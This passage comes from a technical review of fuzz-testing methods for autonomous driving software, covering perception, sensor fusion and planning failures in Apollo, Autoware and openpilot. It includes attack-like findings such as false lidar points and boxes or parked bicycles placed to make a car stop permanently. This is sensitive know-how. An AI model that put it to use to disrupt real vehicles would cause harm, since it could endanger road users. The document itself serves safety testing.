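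A test of the controller alone could have shown the car cutting the corner, but not perception missing the fence. Control moves the car, and the car's new position changes what perception has to recognise. Because this connection between the two faults isn't a message, a tester who fuzzed only the messages between modules would have no obvious place to look for the failure. A closed-loop simulation includes the connection automatically.

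DriveFuzz detected 34 bugs, including one already known, and Kim and colleagues argue that AV-Fuzzer would have missed 26 of them. They base this on an analysis of AV-Fuzzer's code rather than a test of the two fuzzers side by side. AV-Fuzzer starts the same two vehicles from the same positions each time and checks only for collisions between vehicles. The argument is convincing for bugs that need a puddle or a red light, since AV-Fuzzer can't trigger or notice them. The analysis doesn't show which fuzzer would be faster at finding the eight bugs that both could find.

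### Learning which scenarios to try

Changing a scenario slightly in either direction can make a failure disappear. *Neural Network Guided Evolutionary Fuzzing for Finding Traffic Violations of Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhong, Kaiser and Ray, 2021) gives an example in which a slowing car hides a pedestrian from a camera-based driving program. When the car ahead drove at 3 metres a second, the program hit the pedestrian. At 4 metres a second, the pedestrian came into view early enough for the program to brake. At 2 metres a second, the pedestrian came into view late, but by then the ego vehicle was slow enough to stop. A search that tested 2 and 4 metres a second but skipped 3 would miss the failure.

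The fuzzer AutoFuzz keeps its scenarios valid with a grammar built from the simulator's programming interface. The grammar lists each field of a scenario, its permitted range and any constraints between fields, such as a rule that one vehicle may drive at no more than half the speed of another.

AutoFuzz then uses a small neural network to decide which valid scenarios to run. After each batch of drives, the fuzzer trains the network on all the results so far to predict which scenarios will lead to a new violation. It keeps the next candidates with the highest predictions. If a candidate's prediction is uncertain, the fuzzer makes small changes to the scenario's fields, calculated to raise the prediction. When a change breaks a constraint, the fuzzer adjusts the change so that the scenario fits the grammar again.

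To avoid counting the same crash many times, Zhong and colleagues treat two violations as different only if a set share of their fields differ by a set margin. With a margin of 15% and a speed range of 0 to 10 metres a second, speeds of 3 and 4 count as the same. The rule is reasonable, but the pedestrian example shows that a difference of one metre a second can determine whether anyone gets hurt.

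In four kinds of scenario in CARLA, AutoFuzz found roughly 10% to 40% more distinct violations than the next-best method. Zhong and colleagues also tested Apollo 6.0 on left turns at a junction with traffic lights. Across 240 drives, AutoFuzz found an average of 76 distinct violations, compared with 16 for AV-Fuzzer.

Zhong and colleagues also used the failures to retrain the camera-based driving program. A second program, which read the true positions of other road users from the simulator, drove some of the scenarios that the camera-based program had failed, and its successful drives became the training data. The retrained program then passed 75% to 100% of the failed scenarios held out from training, depending on the scenario type. The held-out scenarios were of the same four types as the training scenarios, so this doesn't show that the program became safer in general.

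In *SimADFuzz*, Yang, Zhou and Chen (2024) object that scores like DriveFuzz's ignore the order of events. In their example, three cars meet at a T-junction. One brakes for a car 5 metres away and, a moment later, for another 7 metres away. DriveFuzz would record the smallest distance as 5 metres, so the second encounter would not affect that part of the score.

SimADFuzz instead feeds the whole drive to a neural network. The network receives seven numbers for each vehicle at each time step: two each for position, speed and acceleration, and one for heading. It estimates the probability of a violation, and the fuzzer combines this estimate with the smallest distance, the number of violations so far and the shape of the road. During mutation, the fuzzer removes vehicles that hardly move or keep driving away from the ego vehicle, and adds new ones in their place.

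Yang and colleagues tested InterFuser, a driving program built around a neural network, for six hours with each of four fuzzers. SimADFuzz found 35 distinct violations, TM-Fuzzer found 26, DriveFuzz 18 and AV-Fuzzer three. Only four of SimADFuzz's 35 were collisions; in 20 the car left its lane, and in 11 it got stuck. AV-Fuzzer was at a disadvantage because it never changes the tested car's route. Its drives covered 3% of the map, while SimADFuzz's covered 61%.

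### Searching for more kinds of crash

*Causality-aware Safety Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* introduces Causal-Fuzzer, which separates crashes by the circumstances that led to them. Hitting another car while accelerating probably results from a different error than hitting it while already slowing down, even if the damage is the same.

The fuzzer divides the area around the ego vehicle into sectors and rings, like a dartboard, and records which cells contain other vehicles at each moment. It also records whether the ego vehicle is speeding up, slowing down, turning left or right, or holding its course, and whether a collision has occurred. A statistical method estimates which occupied cells influenced these actions, and which cells and actions contributed to any collision. If a drive produces a new combination of these links, the fuzzer keeps the drive as a seed. It also estimates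 how much each vehicle affected the outcome and mutates the influential ones more often.

On Apollo, Causal-Fuzzer found an average of 98.4 distinct violations, compared with 42.4 for the best of three alternatives, which were random testing and the fuzzers AV-Fuzzer and DoppelTest. It needed an average of 32.1 scenarios to reach the first critical one, while the best alternative needed 71.5. Its lead in distinct violations is less surprising because its search rewards the same kind of variety. The word "causal" needs some care, because the links come from a linear model of recorded drives and connect traffic, actions and crashes, with no information about the modules inside Apollo.

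*From Conflicts to Collisions* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem of repeated crashes more directly. Its fuzzer searches first for traffic conflicts, which it defines as two vehicles reaching the same place within three seconds of each other, and later for collisions. Conflicts are much more common than near misses, so the fuzzer can gather many different ones before it concentrates on any of them.

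In the first stage, a genetic algorithm searches for scenarios with as many conflicts as possible. Suppose the ego vehicle reaches a merging point after 10 seconds and a van after 15, too far apart in time to be in conflict. The fuzzer raises the van's speed by 1 metre per second for the whole approach and runs the scenario again. It can repeat the change in later generations until the two arrive close together.

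The second stage starts from the scenario with the most conflicts and tries to turn them into collisions. The fuzzer picks one conflict and changes the other vehicle's speed shortly before the two paths meet, for example by making it brake sharply in front of the ego vehicle. The score for a scenario with N conflicts is

F = (1/N) Σ (t_c − Δt_i) + (t_c − Δt_min),

where t_c is the three-second limit, Δt_i is the time between the two arrivals in conflict i, and Δt_min is the shortest of these times. With two conflicts of 0.5 and 2 seconds, the first term is the average of 2.5 and 1, or 1.75. The second term is 2.5, so F is 4.25. Scenarios get a high score for having short conflict times overall, with extra weight on the most dangerous conflict.

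Chen and colleagues ran this search on Apollo 7.0 on a straight road, with 1,600 drives in each of three repetitions. It caused an average of 310 collisions of 11 types. AV-Fuzzer caused 302 collisions, but of only five types. A third fuzzer, MOSAT, caused 266 collisions of nine types and reached its first collision soonest. When Chen and colleagues removed the first stage of their search, the number of types fell from 11 to seven. When they also replaced the targeted speed changes with random ones, it fell to four.

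The 2026 experiment used a different version of Apollo from the one Li and colleagues had tested, but AV-Fuzzer again found only about five types of crash, while another search found twice as many on the same road. This is good evidence that AV-Fuzzer found only five types in the earlier test because its search was limited. Even the 2026 experiment tested fairly old software, because it ran Apollo 7.0 in LGSVL, a simulator that has had no updates since 2022.

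Other driving tasks need other measures. APSFuzz, for example, tests automated parking. With the braking assumed earlier, a car moving at one metre a second can stop in about eight centimetres, so δ would be almost the same as the gap to the nearest obstacle.

### Who caused the collision

The other vehicles in most of these experiments follow a script and can cause collisions that no driver could avoid. Researchers use different rules to decide which collisions to count. Causal-Fuzzer assigns fault based on the vehicles' speeds and whether one of them had crossed a lane boundary. Zhong and colleagues counted a collision for the camera-based program only if it happened within view of the front camera and the program had not stopped the ego vehicle. Chen and colleagues didn't try to provoke collisions with a vehicle behind the ego vehicle in the same lane, because the driver behind would probably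 be to blame.

The choice of rule affects the results. Chen and colleagues would avoid a test in which a reckless driver runs into the back of the ego vehicle, while Kim and colleagues reported two bugs of this kind, one in Autoware and one in Behavior Agent, because neither program took evasive action. Most people wouldn't blame the car in front, but an attentive driver with free road ahead might have moved out of the way.

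In one of the four collisions that SimADFuzz found, a pedestrian crossed carelessly at night. InterFuser detected a moving object, then lost track of it and never braked. Yang and colleagues attribute the collision to both the pedestrian and InterFuser.

DoppelTest avoids part of this problem. According to Yang and colleagues, it replaces the scripted vehicles with more copies of the stack under test. If two copies collide, at least one must have driven badly, unless the simulator is at fault. The fuzzer creates new scenarios by adding or removing road users and changing where vehicles start and finish. It can also swap vehicles between two scenarios if their routes cross. Its search favours scenarios with small distances, overlapping paths, many different driving decisions and many violations. Because all the vehicles drive the same way, however, a tester may learn little about how the stack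 copes with an aggressive human driver.

*Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (Cavaleri, Gambi and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to let several vehicles run the stack, with an example of a collision that no test with a single copy would reveal. In the example, a vehicle running the stack avoids a scripted vehicle, and the two also avoid a collision when they swap roles. When both run the stack, with the same starting points and destinations, they collide because each keeps reacting to the other.

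Their fuzzer, EVITA, looks for scenarios with many varied interactions and as few vehicles as possible. It records an interaction when a vehicle changes its planned trajectory and something nearby, such as another vehicle or a traffic light, is a likely reason. Apollo includes the reason for a change in its planning messages. FrenetiX, a research planner that the researchers also tested, makes a new plan at every step whether or not one is needed, so EVITA compares each plan with the previous one and adds up the distances between matching points. If two plans have 30 pairs of matching points and the points in each pair are 20 centimetres apart, the total is six metres. EVITA counts a total above a set threshold as a change of plan.

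EVITA then classifies the change by direction and size, so the search can distinguish a slight drift to the right from a hard stop. According to Cavaleri and colleagues, EVITA triggers a wider variety of interactions than DoppelTest. The collisions in their example come from interactions between two vehicles, each running a complete stack. These collisions are not themselves module conflicts, although a module conflict could make one of the vehicles react badly.

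### Which module failed

A collision shows that the whole system failed, but the same crash can have different causes. Li and colleagues describe a case in which a slow vehicle drifts into Apollo's lane and Apollo hits it from behind. In one run, Apollo's prediction module treated the vehicle as stationary although it was moving at 4.56 metres a second. In another, the prediction module predicted the vehicle's path correctly, but the planning module produced an overtaking path that cut straight across it. The vehicles moved in much the same way in both runs, so a collision oracle would have reported the same result.

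Zhong and colleagues found a similar split between apparent perception and planning failures in Apollo 6.0. On one left turn, the car detected a pedestrian too late to stop. On another, it detected an oncoming truck reliably but planned its speed badly and hit it.

Kim and colleagues traced their bugs by hand. They replayed the recorded messages and checked, in order, whether the sensors measured the surroundings correctly, perception interpreted the data correctly, planning found a feasible path, and control gave suitable commands. This works well when one module makes an obvious mistake, but less well for module conflicts, because each module may pass its own check. In bug 15, for example, perception detected the obstacle, and the obstacle's distance was wrong only for the way planning used it. Other researchers have automated parts of this tracing with replay experiments.

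The cause of a crash may lie outside the driving stack. In one of DriveFuzz's tests, Autoware turned left at a junction, drifted off its path and crashed into a building. The recorded commands showed that Autoware had been steering increasingly far left to correct the error. The collision was caused by a bug in the simulator, CARLA, which had failed to apply the commands properly.

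## Experiments on sensor faults and sensor fusion

Sensor fusion combines the readings of different sensors. Researchers can test fairly directly whether it caused a collision, because they can check in the simulator which sensor was right.

Cars carry several kinds of sensor because each has different weaknesses. A camera gives detailed pictures but works badly in the dark. Radar works in the dark and in most weather but can miss small moving objects. Lidar measures shapes and distances precisely but can't detect colour, so it can't tell a red light from a green one. When their readings conflict, the fusion software has to choose which to use without a correct reading to compare them against.

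Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, considers disagreement between sensors a reason to have fewer of them. Futurism reported that he asked which one wins if lidar or radar disagrees with the cameras. Tesla had already decided to drop radar and rely on cameras, a choice that IEEE Spectrum's *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving* calls controversial because a single type of sensor has no backup. Waymo takes the opposite view, and one of its executives considers lidar and radar important to safety "under all conditions", according to *Waymo experimenting with a generative AI frontier model* (Mathews, 2025).

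Camera and lidar detectors often disagree about which objects are present. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, ran a camera-only detector and a lidar-only detector on the same recordings of real driving. Both detectors found 37.8% of the objects, and neither found 31.2%. They disagreed about almost a third of the objects, with 22.4% found only by the lidar detector and 8.6% found only by the camera detector. The share found only by the camera detector depended heavily on the type of object, and was 16.8% for traffic cones but 2.9% for trucks.

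In this case, two modules produce conflicting descriptions of the same road, and the car's movement depends on how a third module combines them.

### How openpilot combined camera and radar

FusED is a fuzzer that searches for crashes caused by sensor fusion. Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Multi-sensor Fusion Errors in Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems*, tested it on openpilot 0.8.5, which was released in 2021. In this version, separate programs detected vehicles from camera and radar data, and the fusion software combined their results. Each detection included the vehicle's distance ahead, sideways distance and relative speed. Camera detections also included a confidence level.

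openpilot's default fusion rule worked in this order:

1. If the car is moving at less than 4 metres a second and a vehicle is close, use the closest radar detection.
2. Otherwise, if no camera detection has a confidence above 50%, report that there is no vehicle ahead.
3. Otherwise, use the radar detection that best matches the camera's. If none matches, use the camera detection.

Except at low speed, then, radar made no difference unless the camera software was already fairly confident.

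In one simulated drive, a cyclist cut in from the right and was 2.9 metres ahead of the car. The radar measured the distance as 3.9 metres, and the camera estimated it as 11.8 metres with a confidence of only 13.5%. Step 1 did not apply, so the low confidence triggered step 2, and openpilot reported no vehicle ahead. The car accelerated and hit the cyclist.

Averaging the two readings would have given 7.85 metres, still almost five metres too far. Removing the radar would have ended the disagreement but left the car with the worse reading. Always trusting the closest radar detection would have worked here, but Zhong and colleagues point out that the car may then never pass a slow vehicle in the next lane if that vehicle is the closest detection.

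They also tested a popular fusion method from the software company MathWorks. It uses a Kalman filter, which updates its estimate of each object's position with every new measurement. The method matches camera and radar detections to the objects it is already tracking, then returns the two closest objects in the car's lane.

### Searching for crashes that fusion causes

Zhong and colleagues define a fusion fault at time t by the condition

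min_j dist(S_tj, GT_t) + th < dist(F_t, GT_t).

Here S_tj is the reading from sensor j, F_t is the fusion output, GT_t is the ground truth, and th is a tolerance for small errors. The condition holds if at least one sensor's reading is closer to the ground truth than the fusion output is, by more than th.

In the experiments, a value counted as wrong if it was off by more than 4 metres in distance ahead, 1 metre in sideways distance or 2.5 metres a second in speed. A fusion fault means that the fusion output is wrong in at least one of these values while at least one sensor is right in all three. In the cyclist example, the radar's one-metre error is well within the 4-metre limit for distance ahead.

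A fusion error, in their terms, is a crash caused by the fusion method. ISO 26262, a safety standard for the electronics in road vehicles, uses the word "error" differently. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026) explain in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* that the standard defines a fault as an abnormal condition, an error as a wrong value, and a failure as the loss of an intended behaviour. By those definitions, a fusion fault would be an error and a fusion error would be a failure.

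Most fusion faults do no harm. The software may misjudge the distance to a car so far away that it doesn't matter. Many crashes also have nothing to do with fusion. FusED therefore searches with two goals: to make the fusion output wrong while a sensor is right, and to bring about a crash. It tries to minimise the score

F = F_d − F_failure − 2F_fusion.

F_d is distance minus stopping distance, the measure AV-Fuzzer uses. F_failure is 1 if the car crashes and 0 otherwise. F_fusion is the share of time steps in the 2.5 seconds before the crash that have a fusion fault. Suppose two drives crash with the same F_d, but one has fusion faults in 80% of those time steps and the other in 10%. The first drive's score is lower by 2 × (0.8 − 0.1) = 1.4, so FusED favours its scenario.

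Zhong and colleagues ran fuzzing tests on a straight local road and a curved motorway in CARLA. In each scenario, 76 values set the types, speeds and lane changes of six other vehicles, the position of the sun, and the weather. Each search ran 500 drives of up to 20 simulated seconds.

FusED found more fusion errors than both random search and its own genetic algorithm without the fusion goal in all four combinations of road and fusion method. It found between 23% and 65% more than the better of the two, although each result is an average of only three runs.

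### Rerunning the crash with the best sensor

To check whether fusion caused a crash, a tester can rerun the drive with a different fusion method. But openpilot and CARLA normally exchange data with delays that depend on how busy the computer is, so the crash might disappear by chance. Zhong and colleagues removed the delays by making both programs follow the simulator's clock and wait for each other's messages. They then repeated 100 crashes and 100 safe drives without changing anything else, and all 200 ended the same way.

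To test whether the fusion method caused a crash, FusED reruns the scenario and switches to best-sensor fusion 2.5 seconds before the crash. Best-sensor fusion always picks the sensor reading closest to the ground truth, which in the cyclist example is the radar's 3.9 metres. FusED reports a fusion error if the car no longer crashes and discards the case if it still does.

Three of the crashes show how the fusion methods failed. In one, a car collided with another vehicle and blocked the road ahead. The radar reading was accurate, but the camera software's confidence was 49.9%, just below the threshold, so openpilot ignored the blocked road and drove into the car. In another, the camera software overestimated the distance to the car ahead. A radar detection of a truck in the next lane happened to match that wrong distance, so openpilot used the truck's data and braked too slowly. In the third,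 the MathWorks method considered only vehicles already in the car's lane, so it ignored accurate radar data on a police car that was cutting in until it was too late to stop.

The rerun can miss real fusion errors. If neither sensor is accurate enough to prevent the crash, best-sensor fusion fails too, although a method that combined the two readings better might have succeeded. The number of errors counted also depends on when best-sensor fusion takes over, because an earlier switch gives the car more time to brake. In one comparison, FusED found an average of 48.6 distinct fusion errors when the switch came 1.5 seconds before the crash, and 58.3 when it came 3.5 seconds before.

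openpilot's connection to CARLA did not include radar, so Zhong and colleagues built a simulated one. They also rewrote the MathWorks method in another programming language and simplified its filter. They warn that these changes may have introduced fusion errors that the original would not make.

### Whether a better rule is available

Best-sensor fusion uses the ground truth, which no real car has, and this limits what the rerun can prove. Suppose radar detects something four metres ahead and the camera detects nothing, and that these readings are the same for a cyclist as for a reflection from a metal drain cover. Best-sensor fusion brakes for the cyclist and ignores the drain cover, but no real fusion method could do both from these readings alone. The rerun shows that a different choice would have prevented the crash, but a car may not have enough information to make that choice.

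If rerunning a crash scenario with best-sensor fusion prevents the crash, the original fusion method's output led to it. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the original method was to blame, and so argue that the test has no false positives. But they also say that a crash counts as a fusion error if a correct fusion method, without extra knowledge, would have prevented it. The rerun does not establish this, because best-sensor fusion has extra knowledge and, as they acknowledge, no real car could use it.

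Their proposed fix is better evidence that fusion can be improved. They recommend combining radar and camera readings instead of letting the camera dominate, and tracking vehicles that are about to cut in. The MathWorks method already combines the readings, so they added the tracking, which needs no ground truth. The modified method records the sideways position of each object that radar tracks. If a vehicle is getting closer to the ego vehicle's path, the method treats it as a possible leading vehicle even before it enters the lane.

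They replayed the fusion errors with the modified method in control during the final seconds:

| Road | Original fusion method | Distinct fusion errors | Avoided with the modified method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local road | openpilot default | 52 | 43 |
| Local road | MathWorks | 26 | 14 |
| Motorway | openpilot default | 78 | 67 |
| Motorway | MathWorks | 26 | 13 |

The modified method prevented 137 of the 182 crashes (75%), so a usable method could have prevented most of them. For openpilot's default rule, the test replaced the whole fusion method, so it doesn't show how much tracking cut-ins helped. For the MathWorks method, tracking cut-ins was the only change, and the modified version prevented 27 of 52 crashes.

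The larger problem is that Zhong and colleagues replayed only crashes. A method that braked more readily would do well in such a test even if it also braked for many vehicles that never entered the lane. To rule this out, they would also have had to replay drives that ended safely with the old methods and check for new crashes and unnecessary braking.

More recent results suggest that the choice between sensors is hard to improve. Cao and colleagues mapped how reliable camera and lidar detections are around the car, using only distance, direction and the density of lidar points, which a car can measure while driving. When they added the map to four existing fusion programs, detection accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.3 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The largest gain was from 67.5 to 68.8. The program that was already best at adapting to its sensors gained the least.

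Cao and colleagues also trained a model to predict which detectors would find an object. The model was worst at recognising when only the camera detector was right, which is when a fusion method should overrule the lidar. They didn't test whether any car drove more safely, and they studied lidar rather than radar, so the results apply only indirectly to openpilot.

Newer designs still rely heavily on cameras. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes tests of five camera-radar fusion programs with deliberately disturbed images and radar data. Even moderate changes to the images badly reduced accuracy, because the programs depended mainly on the camera. The paper recommends that future systems estimate each sensor's reliability while the car is driving.

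### Broken, dirty and misaligned sensors

FusED searches for traffic situations in which intact sensors give conflicting data, while FADE corrupts the sensors' data and tests whether the driving stack tolerates the faults. *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Tian, Ding and colleagues, 2025), which introduces FADE, models 16 camera faults and eight lidar faults. Some involve damage to the sensor itself, such as a broken lens or a lidar tilted by a bump. Others come from the surroundings, such as snow on the lens or laser pulses from another car's lidar.

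FADE first runs Apollo in a scenario with healthy sensors. If Apollo passes, FADE repeats the scenario with a sensor fault and reports a violation only if Apollo then fails. This avoids blaming the fault for a crash that would have happened anyway. Besides collisions and traffic offences, violations include blocking other road users and failing to reach a destination that Apollo reached with healthy sensors.

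A genetic algorithm then varies the details of the fault, such as the angle of a tilted lidar or the size and transparency of raindrops. It favours faults that make the car drift further from its original path or shorten the estimated time to a collision. If the shortest time is 4 seconds with healthy sensors and 1.5 seconds with the fault, the added risk by this measure is the difference, 2.5 seconds.

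Tian and colleagues ran 100 scenarios for each fault and repeated the experiment ten times. They do not state which version of Apollo they used in the simulations.

| Fault | Sensor | Average violations in 100 scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Tilted sensor | Camera | 0.6 |
| Mist on the lens | Camera | 0.2 |
| Overexposure | Camera | 28.1 |
| Broken lens | Camera | 34.2 |
| Damaged circuits (line fault) | Lidar | 51 |
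| Strong light | Lidar | 65.7 |
| Tilted sensor | Lidar | 95 |

Apollo relied on lidar for the positions of obstacles, so tilting the lidar gave it the wrong positions. When the camera was tilted, the lidar data compensated for the error. Every lidar fault caused more violations than any camera fault.

Fusion also can't help when only one sensor can supply the information. A camera fault that shifted colours towards red made Apollo mistake green lights for red ones and stop at junctions. A shift towards yellow made it treat a yellow light as green and drive through. Fusion doesn't help much either when the same condition affects both sensors. Strong light can overexpose the camera and overload the lidar at the same time, and Tian and colleagues found that this combination made violations considerably more frequent.

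They then tested some of the faults on a physical vehicle running Apollo 6.0 EDU. They covered parts of the camera lens with paper, scattered confetti on it, tilted and moved the lidar, and shone a bright torch at both sensors. For safety, they used cardboard boxes in place of other road users. In each of five rounds, they tried to reproduce ten simulated violations for every type of fault. On average, they reproduced 60% of the violations with a covered lens, 62% with confetti, 82% with a tilted lidar, 80% with a displaced lidar and 92% with strong light.

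These results are unusually good for simulated failures, because most of the failures also occurred on a real vehicle, though about four in ten of the camera failures did not. Tian and colleagues also chose faults that had caused many violations in simulation, so the vehicle tests don't cover dangerous faults that the simulator missed. They don't report repeating the physical drives with healthy sensors, and a cardboard box may be harder to recognise than a person or a car, so some of the failures might have happened without the fault.

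FADE shows that a sensor fault caused a violation, but not that the fusion method handled the sensor data badly. If the lidar is tilted, a better method might detect that the camera data doesn't match and rely less on the lidar, but if both sensors are blinded, no choice between them is good. FADE can't distinguish these cases because it doesn't rerun the drive with a different fusion method.

Possenti and colleagues point out that fusion methods can compensate for a degraded sensor without identifying it. Suppose a car's camera has slipped out of position, but the lidar makes up for it and the car drives normally. If mud then covers the lidar, the car loses its only good source of positions. Possenti and colleagues therefore call for separate software to detect and diagnose faults. They have published a toolkit of 94 ways to alter camera, lidar and radar data, which researchers could use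 to test such software.

### False lidar points in Autoware

Roberts, Teply and colleagues (2025) present *FuzzSense*, a framework for combining different driving fuzzers. Their first example adds false points to lidar data, and they tested it on Autoware.Universe in the AWSIM simulator. When the false points were about 30 metres ahead but outside the lane, the car drove on normally. When the points were in the centre of the road, Autoware detected an obstacle and planned to slow down. When they were close to the car and across its planned path, the car stopped and could not find a way around them.

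Roberts and colleagues describe this as a vulnerability because Autoware failed to filter out the false points. The failure is a module error in perception rather than a module conflict, because braking is the right response to an obstacle across the road and the planning module had no evidence that the obstacle was false. The tested system used only lidar to detect its surroundings, so it had no camera data that might have contradicted the false points. The experiment was a small demonstration without failure counts. It shows how a false obstacle can stop a car, but not how often one would get past a system with several sensors.

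### Missed obstacles that led to collisions

Sensors sometimes miss an obstacle even when they are working properly and the software combines their data. *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Pham, Yang and Yang, 2024) presents SimsV, a fuzzer that looks for such cases in Apollo 7.0 (December 2021). SimsV adds, removes, moves or turns pedestrians, vehicles and animals, swaps their positions or changes their speeds. It then compares Apollo's detections with the simulator's ground truth.

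SimsV uses either the number of missed obstacles or neuron coverage as feedback. Neuron coverage measures how much of a neural network the inputs have activated. The two types of feedback steered the search towards different scenes, and higher neuron coverage did not lead to more missed obstacles.

Pham and colleagues ran 300 five-second drives with each of three setups: camera alone, lidar alone and both together. Fusion gave the best results, but in half of the fusion drives Apollo still missed at least 40% of obstacles on average. The median detection rate was 30% of time steps for pedestrians, compared with 80% for vehicles.

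The researchers then let some of the most dangerous drives continue for up to 45 seconds and observed eight collisions, one unnecessary stop and four cases in which the car ended up in the wrong place. In one collision, Apollo turned left and hit a deer that it had never detected. When they replaced the deer with a pedestrian of normal height, Apollo did not crash. A better choice between the sensors would probably not have prevented the collision with the deer, because nothing suggests that either sensor's software had detected it.

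Other collisions also involved planning. In one drive, Apollo detected a pedestrian and planned a path that accounted for them. Perception then lost the pedestrian for a few time steps, and Apollo planned a new path as if nobody were there. Over the four seconds before the crash, Apollo detected the pedestrian only 45% of the time. Detection became steady about half a second before the crash, too late to stop. A car travelling at 10 metres a second covers five metres in that time, but needs more than eight to stop with the braking assumed earlier.

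Pham and colleagues describe such cases as a chain of failures. The missed detections are module errors, but they became more dangerous because the new plan no longer included a pedestrian whom Apollo had detected moments before. This fits the amplified form of module conflict. Pham and colleagues worked out the causes by inspecting the drives and did not rerun them as FusED does, so it is unclear whether steadier detection alone would have prevented the crash, or whether a planner that retained the pedestrian for another second would have been enough.

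## Experiments on planning rules and competing driving functions

When a car hits a pedestrian its perception software repeatedly lost track of, it is hard to tell how much the planning software contributed. A tester can rule out perception errors as the cause of a bad plan by feeding correct object data directly into the planning code.

In *Too Afraid to Drive*, Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022) used a fuzzer called PlanFuzz to look for harmless objects that make a car stop permanently, brake hard or give up a lane change it needs, rather than for collisions. They call these planning flaws vulnerabilities because someone could place the objects on purpose.

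### A lane that counts as blocked

One of the flaws is in a rule from Apollo 5.0 that checks whether the lane has room for the car. The rule starts with the full width of the lane. For a stationary obstacle on either side, it adds a safety buffer of 0.4 metres and subtracts the part of the lane that the obstacle and buffer cover. If less than 2.11 metres remains, Apollo's default width for the car, the rule treats the lane as blocked.

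Suppose two cardboard boxes stand just outside a lane of width w, one touching each edge. The buffers take 0.4 metres from each side, so the lane counts as blocked if

w − 0.8 < 2.11, or w < 2.91 metres.

Urban lanes can be as narrow as 2.7 metres. The rule leaves 1.9 metres in such a lane, so the car stops, although it would fit between the boxes with almost 30 centimetres to spare on each side. On a single-lane road it has no other way forward and stays stopped. This can happen even when the boxes are up to 5 metres apart along the road.

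The buffer is meant to keep the car from touching an obstacle, but the rule treats the buffer as if it were solid. A human driver would slow down and drive through. Autoware had a similar rule with a buffer of 1.2 metres, so two objects could block a road up to 4.35 metres wide.

### Planning invariants

PlanFuzz needs an oracle that separates needless stops from necessary ones before it can report such a stop as a failure. Wan and colleagues wrote planning invariants for this purpose. Each invariant specifies a driving situation, a condition on the surrounding objects, and the planning decision that should not change as long as the condition holds.

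For lane following, the car should keep driving if all the objects around it are irrelevant to its lane. A vehicle is irrelevant if it follows behind or stays in another lane, and a pedestrian if they are off the road and not heading towards it. A stationary object is irrelevant if every corner p of its outline satisfies

|l(p)| > half the lane width,

where l(p) is the corner's sideways distance from the centre of the lane. The boxes in the example meet this condition, so the stop breaks the invariant.

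The seeds are recorded planning inputs. Wan and colleagues made 40 recordings in the LGSVL simulator, five for each of eight driving situations, including lane changes, junctions and parking. Each planning decision in a recording supplied one seed, for a total of 28,789, although the paper's introduction gives 11,912.

PlanFuzz adds boxes, parked bicycles, pedestrians or vehicles to a seed and mutates their positions and other properties. If a mutation pushes a box onto the road, PlanFuzz moves it to the other side of the road so that the invariant's condition still holds. It also restores the planner's stored state before each test, because earlier decisions can affect later ones.

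### Measuring how close the code is to stopping

The planner's decision is poor feedback for fuzzing because it doesn't change until the car stops. PlanFuzz instead uses the values that the code compares. A developer first marks the lines that produce a stop, which took one of the researchers less than an hour. PlanFuzz then finds the comparisons that lead to those lines and records their values during each test.

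In a 2.7-metre lane with no obstacle nearby, the free width exceeds the car's width by 59 centimetres. A box touching the left edge reduces this margin to 19 centimetres, and adding a second box 30 centimetres outside the right edge reduces it to 9 centimetres. The planner keeps driving in all three cases, but the fuzzer can use the drop in margin as a reason to try moving the second box closer.

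For a comparison that directly controls the stop, the distance is

D = s × (n_away / n) × (d_min / d_max).

Here, s is the number of controlling steps between the comparison and the stop, and n_away/n is the share of times the code took the branch away from the stop. d_min is the smallest difference between the two compared values in this test, and d_max is the largest in the search so far. If s is 1 and the code always takes the branch away from the stop, D is 19/59 = 0.32 with one box and 9/59 = 0.15 with two. PlanFuzz adds up the distances for all the relevant comparisons, giving less weight to comparisons that affect the stop indirectly, and keeps the inputs with the lowest totals.

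### The nine vulnerabilities

Wan and colleagues tested the planners of Apollo 3.0 and 5.0 and one from Autoware.AI 1.14.0, an older generation of Autoware. They found nine vulnerabilities, seven of them in Apollo. Those seven were in both tested versions and in version 6.0, the latest at the time.

They then removed parts of PlanFuzz to test whether it needed them. One reduced version chose inputs at random instead of using the distance. Another kept the distance but no longer forced objects to meet the invariant's condition. They ran each version ten times per seed, for 24 hours each time. The last three columns of the table give the average time in seconds to find each vulnerability.

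| Situation | Planner | Trigger and result | Full PlanFuzz | Without distance | Without condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane following | Apollo | Objects beside the lane: permanent stop | 165 | 1,278 | 276 |
| Lane change | Apollo | Car following behind: no lane change | 19 | 21 | 117 |
| Passing a blocking vehicle | Apollo | Object in front of that vehicle: permanent stop | 16 | 34 | 53 |
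| Passing a blocking vehicle | Apollo | Objects off the road: permanent stop | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Traffic lights | Apollo | Pedestrian standing off the road: permanent stop | 47 | 92 | 167 |
| Traffic lights | Apollo | Pedestrian leaving the junction: emergency stop | 35 | 78 | 148 |
| Stop sign | Apollo | Parked bicycles off the road: permanent stop | 45 | 119 | 208 |
| Lane following | Autoware | Objects beside the lane: permanent stop | 53 | 193 | 327 |
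| Lane following | Autoware | Vehicles in other lanes: emergency stop | 37 | 57 | 188 |

Autoware's lower count does not make it the better planner, because its recordings covered only lane following.

Several of the flaws come from reasonable rules with badly chosen limits. Before changing lanes, Apollo checks for vehicles within 2.5 metres of the target lane's centre. If the lanes are 3.5 metres wide and a 2.11-metre-wide car is driving close behind Apollo in the middle of the same lane, the car's nearer side is 3.5 − 1.055 = 2.445 metres from the target lane's centre. Apollo therefore treats the car as if it were in the target lane, although it is 70 centimetres from the line between the lanes.

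At a stop sign, Apollo waits for road users that arrived before it. It counted any bicycle within 5 metres of the centre of a lane, even a parked one, so two parked bicycles were enough to keep it waiting forever.

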